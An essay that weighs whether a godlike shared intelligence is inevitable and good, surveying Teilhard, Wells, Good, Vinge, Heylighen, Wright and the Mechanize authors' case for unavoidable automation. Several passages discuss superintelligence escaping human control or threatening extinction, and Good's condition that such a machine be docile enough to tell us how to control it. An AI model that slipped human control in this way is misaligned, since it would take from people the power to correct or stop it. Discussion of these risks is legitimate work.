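# Whether technological progress toward a godlike shared intelligence is good and inevitable

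## The two claims and where they come from

For most of a century, writers have argued that technology is creating an intelligence far beyond any single person's, either by linking human minds or by building artificial ones. They include a Jesuit palaeontologist, a British statistician and science-fiction authors. Some describe this intelligence in words that theologians once reserved for God. The writers disagree about what it would consist of, when it would arrive, and whether anyone could or should stop it.

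The argument combines a forecast that a godlike shared intelligence will come with a value judgement that this would be good. Support for the forecast is not support for the judgement, and plenty of people accept one but reject the other. Both also depend on what "godlike shared intelligence" means, and writers use such phrases for quite different things.

### What the intelligence would consist of

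The oldest candidate for a shared intelligence is a network. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* defines the "global brain" to include all the people on the planet and the computers and communication links that connect them. Nobody runs this system, and its thinking happens across all its parts, much as a brain's does across its neurons.

Other writers mean a superintelligence, an artificial intellect that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. The statistician I. J. Good gave an early version of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Such a machine would be "shared" only in a limited sense. It might run on many computers, and everyone might have to live with its decisions, but people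 would not be parts of it.

Humans would be part of the shared intelligence if they merged with their machines. The American futurist Jerome Glenn coined the term "conscious-technology" for this merger. He expected people to adopt implants and wearable computers while machines gained speech and perception, until a mind and the technology supporting it formed one continuous system. The computer scientist Valentin Turchin went further and predicted that people would connect their nervous systems directly, forming a global "superbeing".

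In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge treated these as separate routes to the same event. His four routes were computers that "awake", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. The routes can also be combined, as in *The God Test* (2026), in which the American journalist Robert Wright imagines a planetary brain whose neurons are people and, increasingly, AI systems. Wright calls it a "brain of brains of brains", as quoted in Anil Ananthaswamy's Undark review, *The Case for the AI-Powered Global Brain*.

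People can easily offer evidence for one of these things as though it supported another. By 2010 the English Wikipedia had over 3 million articles, and smaller versions existed in more than 200 other languages. That is good evidence that a network can pool knowledge on a huge scale, but it is no evidence that a machine will outthink everybody. Even the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, the most persistent advocate of the global brain, says in *Conceptions of a Global Brain* that Wikipedia approaches a "world memory" but is still a long way from an active, autonomous brain.

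### What "godlike" means

Heylighen is also the writer who has taken most trouble over the divine comparison. Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden?*, gives the global brain a "pragmatic" version of four traditional attributes of God:

- **Omniscience:** it would know everything needed to solve our problems.
- **Omnipresence:** people could reach it anywhere and at any time.
- **Omnipotence:** it could provide any product or service at negligible cost.
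- **Omnibenevolence:** it would aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

The word "pragmatic" makes Heylighen's claim much more modest than the theological one. Omniscience in his sense covers useful truths rather than every truth, and omnipotence is closer to an excellent supply chain than to the power to create a world. This makes the claim far easier to believe and makes it possible to check, at least roughly, progress on knowledge, reach and cost.

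Benevolence fits less well with the other attributes, because it is an aim and they are capacities. An essayist summarising Heylighen's paper for HuffPost (2014) listed technologies for the capacities: online courses and the semantic web for knowledge, connected devices for reach, and robotics and 3D printing for production. The essayist conceded that benevolence was the hardest to justify with mechanisms, and relied instead on the observation that richer and better educated people tend to be less violent. In another text, Heylighen compares the global brain's emerging powers with the "classic attributes of God", but names only omniscience, omnipresence and omnipotence. He may have left out benevolence for brevity, but without it the comparison gives no reason to think the global brain would be good.

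Vinge used the word "god" in a much less comforting sense. He distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong" superhumanity, a mind that differs from ours in kind. He suggested that speeding up a dog's mind might never produce a single human insight, no matter how long it ran. He ended by quoting the physicist Freeman Dyson, who described God as what mind becomes once it has passed beyond our comprehension. If "godlike" means that, nobody can list in advance what such an intelligence would do for us.

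### Who holds which claim

Heylighen accepts both claims, with reservations. He calls the four attributes "likely" to appear within the next few decades, and in *The Global Brain* he describes his own scenario as "fundamentally optimistic". He also expects problems, including cascading failures in an over-connected world, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a conservative backlash. The HuffPost essayist says more bluntly that this future can't be avoided because evolution can't be stopped.

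Vinge shares this confidence but is much less optimistic. He uses "Singularity" to mean the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over driving progress. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he writes, even if every government on Earth were in deadly fear of it. He thinks the era after it could be "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the scariest. By the end of the essay, though, he wavers, concluding that the new era is too different from ours to fit the classical frame of good and evil.

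The novelist H. G. Wells badly wanted a shared intelligence but did not think it would come about on its own. In *World Brain* (1938), he called it "an immense undertaking but not an impossible undertaking" and spent much of the book complaining that universities were doing nothing about it. In *SUPERINTELLIGENCE, SUPERLONGEVITY, and SUPERHAPPINESS*, the philosopher David Pearce similarly describes superintelligence as something transhumanists "aspire to create".

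That leaves people who think it would be bad and that we can avoid it. Anyone who campaigns for a permanent ban on superintelligent machines belongs here. The free-market critics whom Heylighen describes in his history of the global brain fit more loosely. They abhor the picture of individuals as cells in a collective body and see it as an excuse for totalitarian rule. They were objecting to the idea of society as an organism, but their objection also applies to an organism that thinks. They belong in this group because such a warning makes sense only if people are free to heed it.

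| | It would be good | It would be bad |
|---|---|---|
| **It will come** | Heylighen; the HuffPost essayist | Vinge, for most of his essay |
| **People could refuse it or fail to build it** | Wells; Pearce | Supporters of a permanent ban; free-market critics of the social organism |

Wright and Good do not fit neatly into any cell of the table, because both think the value of the outcome depends on what people do beforehand. Wright expects something like a global brain but thinks it will turn out well only if humanity makes an enormous effort to steer it. Good wrote in his abstract that "the survival of man depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine, but he called the machine our last necessary invention only on condition that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

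### Three grades of inevitability

"Inevitable" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a godlike intelligence will arrive eventually if civilisation survives, that it will arrive soon, or that it will arrive in one particular form.

The claim that a godlike intelligence will eventually arrive is the easiest to defend. It rests on a general principle called the technological completion conjecture, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in works including *The Future of Humanity* (2009). The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states that humanity will eventually obtain every capability that the laws of physics allow, "provided that scientific and technological development efforts do not cease". On this view, if a godlike intelligence is physically possible, humanity will eventually be able to build one.

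This is weaker than it looks, because a civilisation could know how to build something and not build it. So the argument also needs the premise that somebody would go ahead, and Vinge based that premise on competition between firms and states. The proviso matters too, because a permanent ban on research would remove the condition on which the conjecture rests without refuting it.

The conjecture doesn't include a date, so an intelligence that arrived in the year 30,000 would satisfy it as well as one that arrived next spring. To argue that it will arrive soon, a forecaster needs evidence of how fast the relevant technology is improving and how far it still has to go. Vinge relied on the growth of computing power, but he reported wide disagreement about the remaining distance. At a workshop in 1992, a minority of participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of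 a thousand of the human brain. Most put parity ten to forty years off. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about twenty years and the larger in about sixty-six. The participants could therefore have all accepted eventual arrival and still disagreed by about half a century on the date. Vinge himself thought that if the larger figure were right, the hardware trend might level off first and the Singularity might never come at all.

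The conjecture also doesn't predict which form the intelligence will take. It covers every possible capability, so if a planetary network, a superintelligent machine and a human-machine merger are all physically possible, it predicts the ability to make all of them. Which comes first and which matters most depend on costs, on who pays for what, and on decisions not yet made. Good had expected a superintelligent machine. Vinge guessed in 1993 that amplifying human intelligence would be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI, and that the Internet might reach it first. Twenty years later, Heylighen was confident that the intelligence would be spread across people and machines rather than concentrated in one AI system.

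Even a fairly strong belief in inevitability leaves room for choice. Vinge thought prevention was hopeless but still held that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared the situation to an avalanche that small things set off, and added that the right nudge may not be clear.

### From social organism to intelligence explosion

People have compared society to a body since antiquity, often for unattractive reasons. Heylighen retells the story of the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, who calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that if the hands turn on the other organs, the whole body dies. In the nineteenth century, the British philosopher Herbert Spencer made the comparison systematic. He argued in *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896) that societies, like organisms, grow, become more complex as they grow, and consist of parts that increasingly depend on one another.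 Although Spencer did the most to launch the idea of society as an organism, he rejected the collective mind that his successors went on to predict. He thought consciousness was concentrated in a small part of an animal's body but spread among all the members of a society.

The idea of a shared brain came from library work. In 1935 the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet imagined machinery that would register everything in the universe as it happened, so that anyone could call up a passage on a personal screen from an armchair. He was already drawing a comparison with God, remarking that a person absorbed into a being as omniscient as God would have no need of documents.

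Wells set out his own scheme in a lecture at the Royal Institution in London in November 1936. He wanted a permanent world encyclopaedia, with editors in constant touch with every university and research institute. Its standard edition would run to perhaps twenty to forty volumes and be continually revised. It might be a network, "centralise mentally but perhaps not physically". The Marginalian (2022) reprints his description of the result as "a sort of cerebrum for humanity". Wells feared "an improvised knowledge dictatorship" and thought the institution should grow by trial rather than follow a finished plan. But he also believed that the world's knowledge systems "ultimately" must concentrate there, so he was not wholly consistent about its being optional either.

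The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw the project as a destiny. He held that consciousness rises with complexity throughout evolution, and that a layer of thought, the noosphere, follows the biosphere and forms around the Earth as minds connect. He wrote in an essay, dated to 1947 by Vidal (2021) in *Teilhard’s Formation of the Noosphere*, that each passing day makes it a little more impossible to think or act except collectively. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works appeared only after his death in 1955.

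Good's 1965 paper did not draw on any of this. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design machines better than itself, and those machines could do the same. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument does not involve a union of minds, and humans have no further part in the process after they build the first machine.

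The phrase "global brain" came later than all of them. Heylighen credits it to Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, who published a book on the subject in 1982. Russell hoped that meditation and similar practices would bring people worldwide into closer accord. He and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress also argued that, since a brain has some 10 billion neurons and the world would soon have nearly 10 billion people, humanity was approaching the size at which a new level of organisation appears. Heylighen does not oppose their conclusion, but he dismisses this argument as a coarse analogy. Neuroscientists now put the number of neurons nearer 100 billion.

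### The question in 2026

Large language models, which are AI systems trained on vast collections of text, have brought Good's machine and Wells's encyclopaedia together. Wright describes such a model as having "soaked up, in condensed form" the knowledge spread across the noosphere. Training one takes a few months, whereas Wells had imagined an army of editors working in perpetuity. The forecasters' record is still a reason for caution. Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has about four years left. But Wells had to plead with his audience to begin, while Wright is writing about systems that companies already sell, and one of his chief worries is that some of the people deploying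 them will be incautious.

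## The evolutionary case for a planetary mind

Wright revives an argument that Teilhard made in the 1940s. Teilhard thought that evolution had been heading towards a planetary mind since life began, and that human history was the final stage. Heylighen and Wright expect something similar, but they leave out the theology and rely on natural and cultural selection. If their argument works, it gives a stronger reason to expect a shared intelligence than enthusiasm for the latest machines does.

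### Teilhard's road to the Omega Point

In *The Formation of the Noosphere*, Teilhard de Chardin noted that humans are anatomically a minor offshoot of the primates, yet their spread across the planet matches or exceeds that of whole groups such as the reptiles. He attributed this to a change in the direction of evolution when humans appeared. Until then, he argued, species had only branched and drifted further apart. Humans could reflect, by which he meant that they were aware of their own knowledge. Creatures that reflect can also teach one another and plan together, so the human branches began to converge.

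He then identified the organs of the resulting body. He thought heredity had largely moved from genes to schools, libraries and laws. Machines had joined into one worldwide mechanism, because each new machine depended on all the others. Radio, television and the first electronic computers were linking people into "a Brain of brains". He saw even unemployment as useful, since people whom machines had freed from manual labour could do research. He qualified the comparison with a brain, noting that individual people think, unlike individual nerve fibres, and he admitted that no superhuman centre of consciousness had yet appeared.

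Teilhard's argument rests on what he called the law of "consciousness and complexity": in the history of life, more complex organisms have been more conscious. Humanity is now assembling itself into something more complex than any organism, so a higher consciousness should follow. Because the Earth is round, a growing population can't keep spreading out, and this presses people together. Teilhard expected people to become steadily more unanimous, and reasoned that this process must end somewhere. "Every cone has an apex", he wrote. At the apex, perhaps several million years from now, humanity would be "psychically centered upon itself".

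That essay describes the apex in almost purely biological terms. Elsewhere Teilhard called it the Omega Point and, according to *The Cosmo-Mystic*, identified it with Christ. *The Christian Phenomenon*, the epilogue to his best-known book (Teilhard de Chardin, 1955), likewise makes Christ the centre and end of history. He did not expect individuals to dissolve in the union. Dialogue Institute's *Teilhard* contrasts his view with Buddhist nirvana and quotes his claim that the universal future must be "Hyper-Personal".

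Even without the theology, the argument has a large gap, because all the evidence for the law comes from individual organisms with nervous systems. Nobody has observed a society, simple or complex, that was conscious as a whole, so extending the law to humanity assumes the point in dispute. The cone is also only an illustration of convergence, not evidence for it. Two languages can borrow from each other for a thousand years without becoming one, and two societies might likewise influence each other without merging.

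Teilhard's biology is also outdated. Vidal, a sympathetic commentator, points out that Teilhard believed in orthogenesis, the theory that a built-in tendency drives evolution along set lines towards perfection, which biologists have abandoned. Teilhard also gave only a single parenthesis to the question of why cohesive groups do better than loose ones. Mainstream biologists mostly dismissed selection between groups in 1966, and its defenders needed long and sophisticated arguments to revive it. Vidal thinks the idea of the noosphere can survive these problems, because the Russian geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky held a secular version of it at about the same time. But any secular version still has to include some reason for the noosphere to form.

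### Heylighen's mechanism

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen tries to supply one. He regards evolution as a kind of learning. Things vary, the variants that don't work disappear, and those that remain embody information about what works. Whenever people, firms or techniques compete, the one that gets more output from the same input tends to win, so efficiency rises whether or not anyone aims for it. Heylighen calls this "ephemeralization", a word he borrows from the American inventor Buckminster Fuller. His examples include the real price of food, which fell by 75% in half a century, and irrigation systems that carry water straight to the roots and can be a hundred times more effective than ditches.

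Greater efficiency means less friction, Heylighen's word for anything that weakens a cause before it reaches its effect. Hitting the first of a long row of billiard balls may move a dozen of them, but if the balls are soft clay, the motion stops almost at once. Better ships, roads and cables reduce friction in society, so what a factory does now affects customers and competitors thousands of miles away.

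People therefore affect many more strangers than they used to, and often get in their way. For example, two drivers who arrive at a narrow crossing from different directions can block each other, though neither means harm. A simple priority rule lets both through. Heylighen thinks that institutions in general are rules of this sort, and that they can arise without a planner because conflict wastes resources, so those involved keep changing what they do until they find something that obstructs them less.

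One step in the argument explains how strangers can coordinate without talking. Biologists use the term "stigmergy" for cooperation through traces that individuals leave in a shared environment. An animal that crosses a field flattens some grass. The next animal finds that route easier and flattens it further, until there is a path that benefits them all, though none of them set out to make one. Ants do much the same with scent, which builds up on trails that lead to food.

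Heylighen sees this happening on the web. Anyone who links to a useful page leaves a trace, and Google's PageRank algorithm combines millions of these traces into a ranking that guides other users. He compares this with learning in the brain, where connections that neurons use successfully grow stronger. On Wikipedia the traces are pieces of text, so people who never meet can correct and extend one another's work and produce something new. He likens that to conscious thought, especially that of a person who works out an idea by writing and rereading notes.

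Heylighen expects the internet to develop from a medium that carries people's interactions into a mediator that will "direct, and eventually control" them for mutual benefit, much as a path made by animals starts to guide them once it is well worn. This change would be a metasystem transition, Turchin's term for separate systems joining under a new level of control, as when single cells formed multicellular organisms.

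The early steps in this chain are hard to dispute. Competition rewards efficiency, and cheap communication multiplies contacts. But efficiency helps people achieve whatever they are competing at, and Heylighen's own list includes selling soft drinks and making religious converts. The step from conflict to good institutions is much weaker. Drivers can agree on a fair rule, but friction also falls when the strongest party wins outright and everyone else learns to avoid it.

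Heylighen expects trouble along the way. He warns that the more people each person has to deal with, the greater the threat of competition and conflict. He complains that the internet has grown too fast for its institutions to keep up, causing confusion, information overload and cybercrime. A discovery posted online could improve lives around the world within days, but he thinks it will more probably be lost among masses of less relevant material. He also accepts that the present use of many natural resources is unsustainable. Evolution proceeds by trial and error, so he allows for setbacks and "overshoots".

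But he treats nearly all of these as obstacles that further evolution will eventually remove. I think this is too optimistic, because trial and error works best when the errors are small and people survive to try again.

### Growth that reaches infinity

Each improvement in the medium helps people to innovate, and some of their innovations improve the medium. Heylighen wants to show how fast such a loop can run, and he borrows a model that Andrey Korotayev and colleagues built to explain the growth of world population. N is the number of people, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants:

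dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the first equation, population grows until it nears bT, the number of people that existing technology can support. In the second, technology grows faster when there is more of it to build on and when there are more people to invent things. If both equations hold for long enough, population settles at a fixed fraction of the ceiling, namely a/(a + c). N and T then rise in proportion, and the second equation reduces to:

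dN/dt = cN²

Under ordinary exponential growth, the increase is proportional to N and the doubling time never changes. Here the increase is proportional to N squared, so every doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next takes 50 and the one after that 25. The series 100 + 50 + 25 + … never ends, but it adds up to only 200, so infinitely many doublings fit into 200 years. Calculus gives the exact date. Dividing by N² and integrating from a starting population N₀ at time zero gives:

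1/N₀ − 1/N = ct, and therefore N = N₀/(1 − cN₀t)

The denominator reaches zero when t = 1/(cN₀), and at that moment N becomes infinite. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity and this kind of growth hyperbolic.

The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. It fails after that because people began to have smaller families. Heylighen replies that the loop has continued with "human potential" in place of population, since healthier, richer and better educated people invent more even if their number doesn't grow.

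That is plausible, but it makes the model harder to test, and testability was its main virtue. Demographers can count people, whereas Heylighen concedes that human potential "may be difficult to quantify", so it is hard to check whether it follows a hyperbola. His most striking evidence is that the speed of information transmission rose about 100 billion times in 200 years, from 0.03 bits per second for a letter on horseback to billions for optical fibre. But this compares a single letter with the fastest cables. A courier carrying a thousand letters would have managed 30 bits per second, which cuts the improvement by a factor of a thousand.

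The date of about 2040 doesn't come from the equations either. Heylighen collects four estimates by other people:

| Source of the estimate | Date of the singularity |
|---|---|
| Vinge, from machine intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, from world population | 2026 |
| The futurist Ray Kurzweil, from technological trends | 2045 |
| Johansen and Sornette, from population, economic and financial curves | 2052, give or take ten years |

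He takes 2040 as a rough centre, "give or take a decade or two", and says he cares much less about the date than about the transition itself. His caution is sensible, because one of the four dates comes from the population curve that he has just described as broken.

That date is also about to fall due. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to historical population figures and published the result in *Science* under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Their formula for the population in year t was:

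N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

This gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the actual population was about 3 billion. It gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the actual population was a little over 6 billion, and about 27 billion for 2020, when it was under 8 billion. It gives more than a trillion for October 2026.

So the curve still fit fairly well forty years after publication, although the feedback behind it had begun to fail within a few years. Forecasters could not have foreseen that failure from the curve's excellent fit to more than two thousand years of history. This doesn't refute Heylighen's mechanism, since technology could keep accelerating after population growth slowed, but it does undermine the practice of reading a date off the curve. Any real quantity that follows a hyperbola must depart from it before reaching infinity, and a forecaster can't work out from the equation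 how long before.

### Wright's non-zero-sum games

Wright's Metanexus essay *Nonzero*, which condenses his 1999 book of the same name, uses game theory where Heylighen uses cybernetics. In a zero-sum game such as tennis, one player's gain is the other's loss, while in a non-zero-sum game both can gain or both can lose. Wright's extreme case is Apollo 13, whose three astronauts would either all get their stranded spacecraft home or all die in it.

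Wright thinks human history follows one pattern. A new technology creates potential gains from dealing with more people, or with the same people in richer ways, and people then develop social structures that realise those gains. Over thousands of years, this has taken societies from hunter-gatherer villages to a world economy. When he bought a Honda minivan, he was playing a non-zero-sum game with thousands of people in various countries who had helped build it and whose wages he was helping to pay. He sees the same logic in biology, where the genes in one body are in much the same position as the astronauts. He calls today's global interdependence the "virtually inevitable" outcome of cultural evolution.

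Wright claims that mutual gains outweigh the losses in the long run, though he grants that the powerful often exploit the weak. He also addresses obvious counterexamples such as the fall of Rome and China's long apparent stagnation. The essay doesn't tally the gains and losses, but the book surveys Polynesian chiefdoms and the Aztecs as well as Eurasian societies. Similar trends in several partly separate histories are better evidence than a trend in one. However, there is only one history to use as evidence for the final step to a planetary scale.

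Wright (2023) also sees some merit in three of Teilhard's ideas that critics consider unscientific: that the noosphere serves a purpose, that its growth brings moral progress, and that all matter has an inner, psychic side. He believes each has a more scientific version, and his Metanexus essay, *How Right Was Teilhard?*, suggests what these might be.

To judge whether evolution has a purpose, Wright asks whether it keeps moving towards the same result under changing conditions, and whether it adjusts by processing information, as a plant does when it turns towards the light. He says it does both, and that this is evidence of purpose, though not proof. His test seems too easy to pass, because bacteria that evolve resistance to one drug after another also pass it, and few people would see a higher purpose in that. On moral progress, he argues that trade encourages tolerance because it is against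 your own interest to bomb the people who build your car. On the inner side of matter, he finds it plausible that consciousness accompanies complex information processing.

### Why the games multiply

In 2026 a critic who shares Wright's sympathy for Teilhard objected that the existence of non-zero-sum games, in which people could gain by cooperating, doesn't explain why they have become more common. Wright answers that new technology creates these games, but he then needs to explain why technology keeps connecting people more than it divides them.

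The critic's own explanation is that evolution itself evolves. Culture added a second process, faster than genetic evolution, in which memes (units of culture such as habits and norms) pass directly from one individual to another. To illustrate this, the critic wrote a small simulation with a fixed number of creatures, each with 100 genes and 100 memes that can be on or off. Each creature wants one meeting per round for every gene or meme that is on, so ten genes and five memes make fifteen meetings. All genes and memes start off, and twenty meetings a round is best for survival.

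With genes alone, natural selection brings the creatures close to twenty meetings, as expected. The critic then added culture. Whenever two creatures meet, each picks up one randomly chosen meme from the other, and there are ten rounds of meme exchange for every round of genetic selection. The number of meetings almost doubles. A creature with many sociable memes meets more of the others and passes on more of its memes, so sociability spreads even though the creatures would be better off with less of it. Genetic selection then favors creatures with less inherited sociability, which falls nearly to zero.

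The simulation shows that contact can keep growing after it stops benefiting the people involved, so the growth of connection does not prove that connection is good for people. People in the simulation link up even when it leaves them worse off, unlike in Wright's account, where they link up because they gain by it.

It proves much less about what happened in history. The critic assumed that memes spread through meetings and that some memes cause meetings, and the result follows closely from those assumptions. In a conversation with the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson, published in *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), Heylighen complained that modellers tend to adjust their rules until they get something that looks nice and then announce that they have proved what will happen. They have shown only what those agents do under those rules.

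The simulated society also reaches a new equilibrium and stays there. It has no technology and its population never grows, so it doesn't answer the original complaint against Wright, that he fails to explain a continuing expansion from villages to a planet. The population model explains this expansion better, because more people produce more technology, which in turn supports more people. Wright could add this feedback loop to his argument, but the loop tends to stop without warning.

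### Complexity without a drive

The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould questioned whether there was any trend to explain. In *Full House* (1996), he argued that life began close to the lowest complexity that a living thing can have. Random change could not make it much simpler, so it could spread only towards greater complexity. Most organisms are still bacteria, but the complexity of the most complex organism will tend to rise over time, even if every lineage is just as likely to become simpler as more complex. Gould compared this to a drunk staggering along a pavement between a wall and a gutter, who will end up in the gutter without ever having headed for it.

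Wright replies with a thought experiment in which a very long-lived extraterrestrial prunes the tree of life. If she wiped out everything that flies, flight would evolve again, as it has several times already. Eyesight has also evolved repeatedly. He concludes that, given enough time, natural selection was almost bound to produce a species about as intelligent as ours. But his argument depends on technological intelligence, which as far as anyone knows has evolved only once. Heylighen acknowledges Gould's criticism and simply says that on the largest scale evolution is "clearly progressive".

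Gould's argument weakens the case less than it first appears to. Even a random spread away from minimum complexity raises the maximum, and a planetary mind needs only one lineage to become complex enough. The argument does remove any assurance that a lineage will keep growing more complex, or that it will do so quickly. But Gould accepted that cultural change can have a real direction, because people can pass on what they learn during their lives and combine inventions from separate traditions. Heylighen's case, and most of Wright's, concerns culture. Gould's objection is a much bigger problem for Teilhard, who in *The Position of Man in Nature and the Significance of Human Socialization* called living beings the "higher aim" of evolution.

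### A planet without rivals

Wilson raised a different difficulty in his conversation with Heylighen. Engineers know that they can't get the best out of a complex system by perfecting each part separately. Wilson thinks the same is true of evolution, and that a whole system becomes well adapted only when selection acts on whole systems. He thinks beehives meet this condition but much of nature does not. In some primate societies, the strongest animals bully all the others. Such a society may last because it is stable, even if it doesn't work well for the group. Heylighen's account of institutions fails to exclude this kind of low-friction outcome.

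There is only one global society, so it has no rivals to compete with. On Wilson's principle, competition may therefore produce well-run firms, religions and nations without producing a well-run global society. Wilson says that something like a noosphere exists at those intermediate scales but, for the most part, not yet globally, and that a global one is "what we need to create".

Heylighen thinks this is too gloomy. He says people notice coordination only when it fails and overlook successes such as science, which is already a single worldwide enterprise. He also argues that a whole system can adapt through local adjustments, as each agent adapts to its neighbours and they adapt to theirs. Suppliers in a market, for example, respond to shortages without knowing the state of the entire economy. He adds that selection doesn't have to kill anything, since Belgium survives when its voters replace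 one government with another. Wilson is unconvinced, and points out that most innovation in business comes from new companies replacing ones that have failed.

Heylighen seems to be right on the narrow point that a single system can try one arrangement after another and drop those that fail, just as a person can learn without competing against copies of himself. But this works only if somebody notices that the whole is doing badly and the whole survives the mistake. Wilson asks for this kind of checking, with constant experiments that people judge by their effects on the entire system. Heylighen doubts that anyone can usually trace those effects, but he grants that local adjustment hasn't worked well for global warming. If Wilson is right, people would have to organise a well-functioning planetary mind on purpose, which makes it possible but much less inevitable.

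Wright agrees that enemies were a major reason societies united in the past. Greek city-states that had enslaved and occasionally massacred one another's citizens drew together when they needed each other against the Persians. A united planet would have no outside enemy, but he thinks environmental damage and the danger of economic collapse can unite people instead.

He cites an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who divided the boys at a summer camp into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The boys soon traded insults and punches, and once had a full-scale riot. Sherif then gave both groups shared problems, such as a broken-down truck and a fault in their water pipeline. Hostility faded, and some former enemies became lasting friends. The experiment shows that people can unite without a human enemy. It is weaker evidence about governments, because the boys all needed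 the water and could see at once when it came back. Climate change harms countries unequally, and each can hope that others will deal with it.

### What *The God Test* adds

*The God Test* presents AI as both a new part of the global brain and a new common threat. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), Wright describes it as a threshold in the history of life, because no new kind of intelligence had ever rivalled human intelligence before.

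Wright also thinks that AI systems came about through something like evolution. Developers had language models adjust their internal settings to predict the next piece of text, and the models developed their own way of representing what words mean without being told. Networks that learned to recognise images likewise developed detectors for edges. The human visual system also has edge detectors, which he attributes to millions of years of natural selection.

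This strengthens the forecast in one respect. Wright counts AI systems among the neurons of his global brain, and they don't have to be born and raised. If they can invent things, the loop between inventors and technology could restart without further population growth.

The prospect of superintelligent AI weakens the grounds for expecting a good result. Non-zero-sum games encourage cooperation when each side has something the other needs. Honda's workers needed customers, for example, and genes need a working body. An AI system that did everything better than people might not need them. Wright leaves open whether humanity can have a "win-win relationship" with a superintelligence, and he worries that competition between laboratories, companies and countries could put its development beyond anyone's control.

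In *But China!*, Kuo reads the book as claiming that a global brain has become necessary and that no realistic alternative would protect human interests. This doesn't mean that a global brain will come, since people often fail to get what they need. Humanity can fail the test in Wright's title, and he thinks passing it will take more international governance and less tribal thinking. He hopes a common danger will naturally push nations together to some extent, as his older theory would suggest, but he isn't counting on it.

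## The case that competition makes powerful AI unavoidable

Wright worries that competition could put AI beyond anyone's control. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil argue in *The future of AI is already written* (2025) that nobody ever had much control over technology. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the bottom. They expect machines to end up doing every human job. That would not by itself make the machines a godlike intelligence, but their work would include designing better machines, which Good expected to set off an intelligence explosion.

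The three founded Mechanize, a start-up working to automate jobs, and they end their essay by inviting software engineers to "help accelerate the inevitable". They stand to gain if readers believe them, so each of their premises needs checking.

### The Mechanize argument

Barnett and colleagues start from the fact that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or electric lights before learning to generate electricity. They call this web of dependencies the "tech tree" and say that people discover it rather than design it.

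Proponents of this view cite inventors who reached the same result independently. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both found the process now used to smelt aluminium. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical design. Proponents also cite civilisations that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached the Americas in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies.

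The next premise, about incentives, is that a society can give up a technology that has a good substitute, but not one that offers a quick, overwhelming and irreplaceable advantage. They explain America's retreat from nuclear power by the fact that coal and gas could do the same work, and give nuclear weapons as an example of the second kind. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American attempts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years. The world seems to have refused human cloning, but they reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, so one generation of restraint proves little.

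Barnett and colleagues put AI in the same class as nuclear weapons. A person using a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They argue that countries that use such machines will outgrow those that don't, so the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to achieve it. They recommend hastening it because they expect it to bring abundance and much longer lives.

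The premise about dependencies is true, but it establishes only what has to come first, not what comes next or when. Italian craftsmen were making spectacles before 1300, and the earliest well-documented telescopes appeared in the Netherlands in 1608. Early lenses may have been too poor for telescopes, but three centuries is a long gap for an invention that supposedly follows quickly once its prerequisites exist.

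The argument depends more on the premise about incentives, which could easily become circular. If people abandon a technology, a defender can always say it must not have been valuable enough. Barnett and colleagues partly avoid this by naming two factors that someone could estimate in advance, the cost of substitutes and the speed of the payoff. Both make AI look hard to resist. But the robot example shows only that companies would want full automation, not that they will be able to build it by any particular date or that governments determined to stop them would fail.

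### What multiple invention shows

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a paper on whether inventions are inevitable. It listed 148 simultaneous discoveries, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks covering 1420 to 1901. They found five "exclusive" inventors of the steamboat and at least six men who claimed to be the first to run a railway on electricity.

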